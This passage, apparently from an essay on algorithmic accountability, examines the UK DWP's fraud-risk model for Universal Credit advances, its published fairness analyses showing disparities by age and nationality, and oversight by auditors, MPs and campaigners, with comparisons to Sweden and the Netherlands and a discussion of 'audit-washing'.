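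In February 2024 DWP analysed whether the model treated groups equally. It found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. The 11-page analysis became public because the Public Law Project obtained it through a freedom-of-information request, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports.

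A statistically significant gap can be small. If a model scores 500,000 people in each of two groups and flags about 1 per cent of them, the earlier formula implies that a test would usually detect a gap of only 0.06 percentage points. DWP could therefore have been right that some of its disparities were harmless, but the public needed to know the size of each gap to judge that.

The Stack reports that members of parliament had also asked DWP to share its latest fairness assessment, "in confidence if necessary". The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, later concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. According to the Public Law Project, DWP responded by promising to publish its analysis of bias.

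It did so in July 2025. The new assessment showed two kinds of disparity:

| Group | Likelihood of referral to a caseworker | Likelihood that the caseworker rejected the request |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | Higher than for UK nationals | About the same as for UK nationals |
| Claimants aged 35 and over | Higher than expected | Lower |

The nationality result resembles the Swedish result for foreign background. The age result is harder to defend, because the model sent more older people to caseworkers on weaker grounds.

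In its public test, DWP could assess only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because it had too little data on the others. The internal 2024 analysis had also covered disability and marital status. Amnesty International told the committee that DWP might have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

In its assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP weighed these results against its safeguards and the size of the fraud problem. It decided that keeping the model was reasonable and proportionate, and said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities. DWP promised details in a later "effectiveness assessment". That assessment is the subject of *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), sent to the committee that July.

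The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) states that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. It also credits DWP with becoming more open, and notes that the model found fraud risk about three times as well as random selection. None of its six recommendations is to reduce the disparities or collect the missing data, and in one the audit office encourages DWP to build on its use of data analytics. The auditors were examining value for money, so they may have seen fairness as a side issue.

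Even on value for money, the case for the model is fairly weak. DWP told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or about £700 for each of the around 7,000 requests that it identified and caseworkers then rejected. DWP did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the savings exceeded the model's cost.

In August 2026 another outside body, the IMA, which monitors citizens' rights, reported on the model after visiting the department and seeing classified information. IMA (2026) reports that this assured it that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. But that doesn't explain why non-UK nationals were more likely to face a referral. As in the Dutch example of women and hidden partners, a model can single out a group through other facts about its members.

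### The next British model

An MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. A minister replied on 22 October 2026 that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The reply may be literally true, because the advances model refers requests to caseworkers, but it does not help anyone find out whom the model affects.

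Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify Universal Credit claims for review. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

Many more people could be affected this time. DWP's Targeted Case Review programme reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025. In 2024–25, 20 per cent of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with 24 per cent in a random sample. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the reviews look for larger errors while the random sample counts errors as small as 10p. Still, four out of five reviews that year found nothing wrong, so a more accurate model could spare many claimants an unnecessary review.

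To show that the new model achieves this, DWP would have to compare it with random selection, using the same definition of an error, and break down the results by group. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's report based on internal documents, says that the department had also found disparities in its fairness analyses of other pilot models.

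DWP also has far more money at stake than it had with the advances model. It expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, and the government has awarded it £6.7 billion over nine years to tackle fraud and error, on the understanding that this will produce savings. A department in that position will find it hard to give up a model that meets its savings target, even if an auditor finds the model unfair.

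The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP follow-up* (2026) announced an autumn inquiry in which MPs would question senior officials about fraud, error and innovation. The National Audit Office published *DWP's approach to innovation* for that inquiry in October. The report concludes that DWP is "experimenting in valuable ways" but should apply good practice more consistently.

### What came before each change

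| | Sweden | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | ISF's report in 2018; journalists' analysis in 2024 | Audit of nine algorithms in 2022 | DWP's own analyses in 2024 and 2025 |
| Publicity | Press investigation and Amnesty's campaign | The Court's published report | Documents obtained by campaigners; questions from MPs |
| Legal power | Data protection inquiry, closed without a ruling | Court's right to examine the systems | Freedom-of-information law |
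| Money and alternatives | New data from employers | No clear role | Small savings from the advances model; large ones expected from reviews |
| What changed | Agency withdrew the model | Agencies improved their documentation | DWP published its results and promised to retrain the model |

Sweden offers the best evidence that an audit finding alone may not be enough to make a government act. ISF had collected the data and reached its conclusion by 2018, but the agency kept the model for another seven years. It withdrew the model only after the press published the findings and IMY began asking questions. However, the AI Act and the employers' data arrived in the same period, and any of these could have been decisive. The agency may also have had several reasons and told reporters the least embarrassing one.

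Three cases can't separate these causes. They are well documented partly because journalists and campaigners took an interest in them, so they are weak evidence about agencies that quietly fixed a fault or ignored an audit that nobody read. The outcomes also differ in kind, from withdrawing a model to writing a privacy assessment. Amsterdam doesn't fit the pattern, because its alderman stopped Smart Check after the city's own pilot, without a regulator forcing him to.

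A better study would follow many audits, including obscure ones, and record what each agency did about each recommendation. The National Audit Office already publishes a tracker of all its recommendations since April 2019. But a study of recommendations would still miss the disparities in the advances model, because the auditors made no recommendation about them, at least in the 2025 report.

### Audit-washing

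An audit can also make things worse if it gives a system undeserved credibility. Critics call this "audit-washing", after "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. The German Marshall Fund policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit may excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. An agency that can point to a completed audit may find it easier to dismiss complaints.

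The paper's examples involve companies. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases on condition that the company obtains an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period it covered. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company with modest goals can do well.

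Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, which was that the company had not committed to following it. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In 2020 the auditors produced an 89-page report that strongly criticised Facebook's decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said that the recommendations would be only as good as the action Facebook took on them.

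To prevent audit-washing, the German Marshall Fund proposes that every audit regime should settle four questions:

- **Who** carries out the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- **What** does it cover: the model alone, or also the staff and incentives around it, and at which stage of the system's life?
- **Why** is it taking place: to check compliance with a particular law, to confirm what the operator says about the system, or to serve a broader ethical goal?
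- **How** will the auditors judge the system, and by which published standard?

The same questions can be used to test the government audits. The Swedish agency's check fails on "who" and "how" because the agency wrote it itself, set very wide limits and kept the results to itself. DWP's 2025 assessment does better because the department published it, but DWP was still judging its own model, and it limited "what" to the characteristics for which it had data. The IMA was independent, but the public can't check its conclusion because the evidence is classified.

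A stricter standard also has a drawback. If DWP had waited until it could test all nine characteristics, it might have published nothing, and the audit office would have had no figures on age and nationality to report. A limited audit does much less harm when its report clearly lists the groups left out.

The four questions would not have solved Facebook's problem, because an audit can have an independent auditor, a broad scope, a clear purpose and a published standard and still lead to nothing if nobody has to respond. The Dutch state secretary at least intended to report to parliament by a certain date. DWP promised to retrain its model but had no target for how far the disparities had to fall, so it could keep that promise and leave older claimants little better off.
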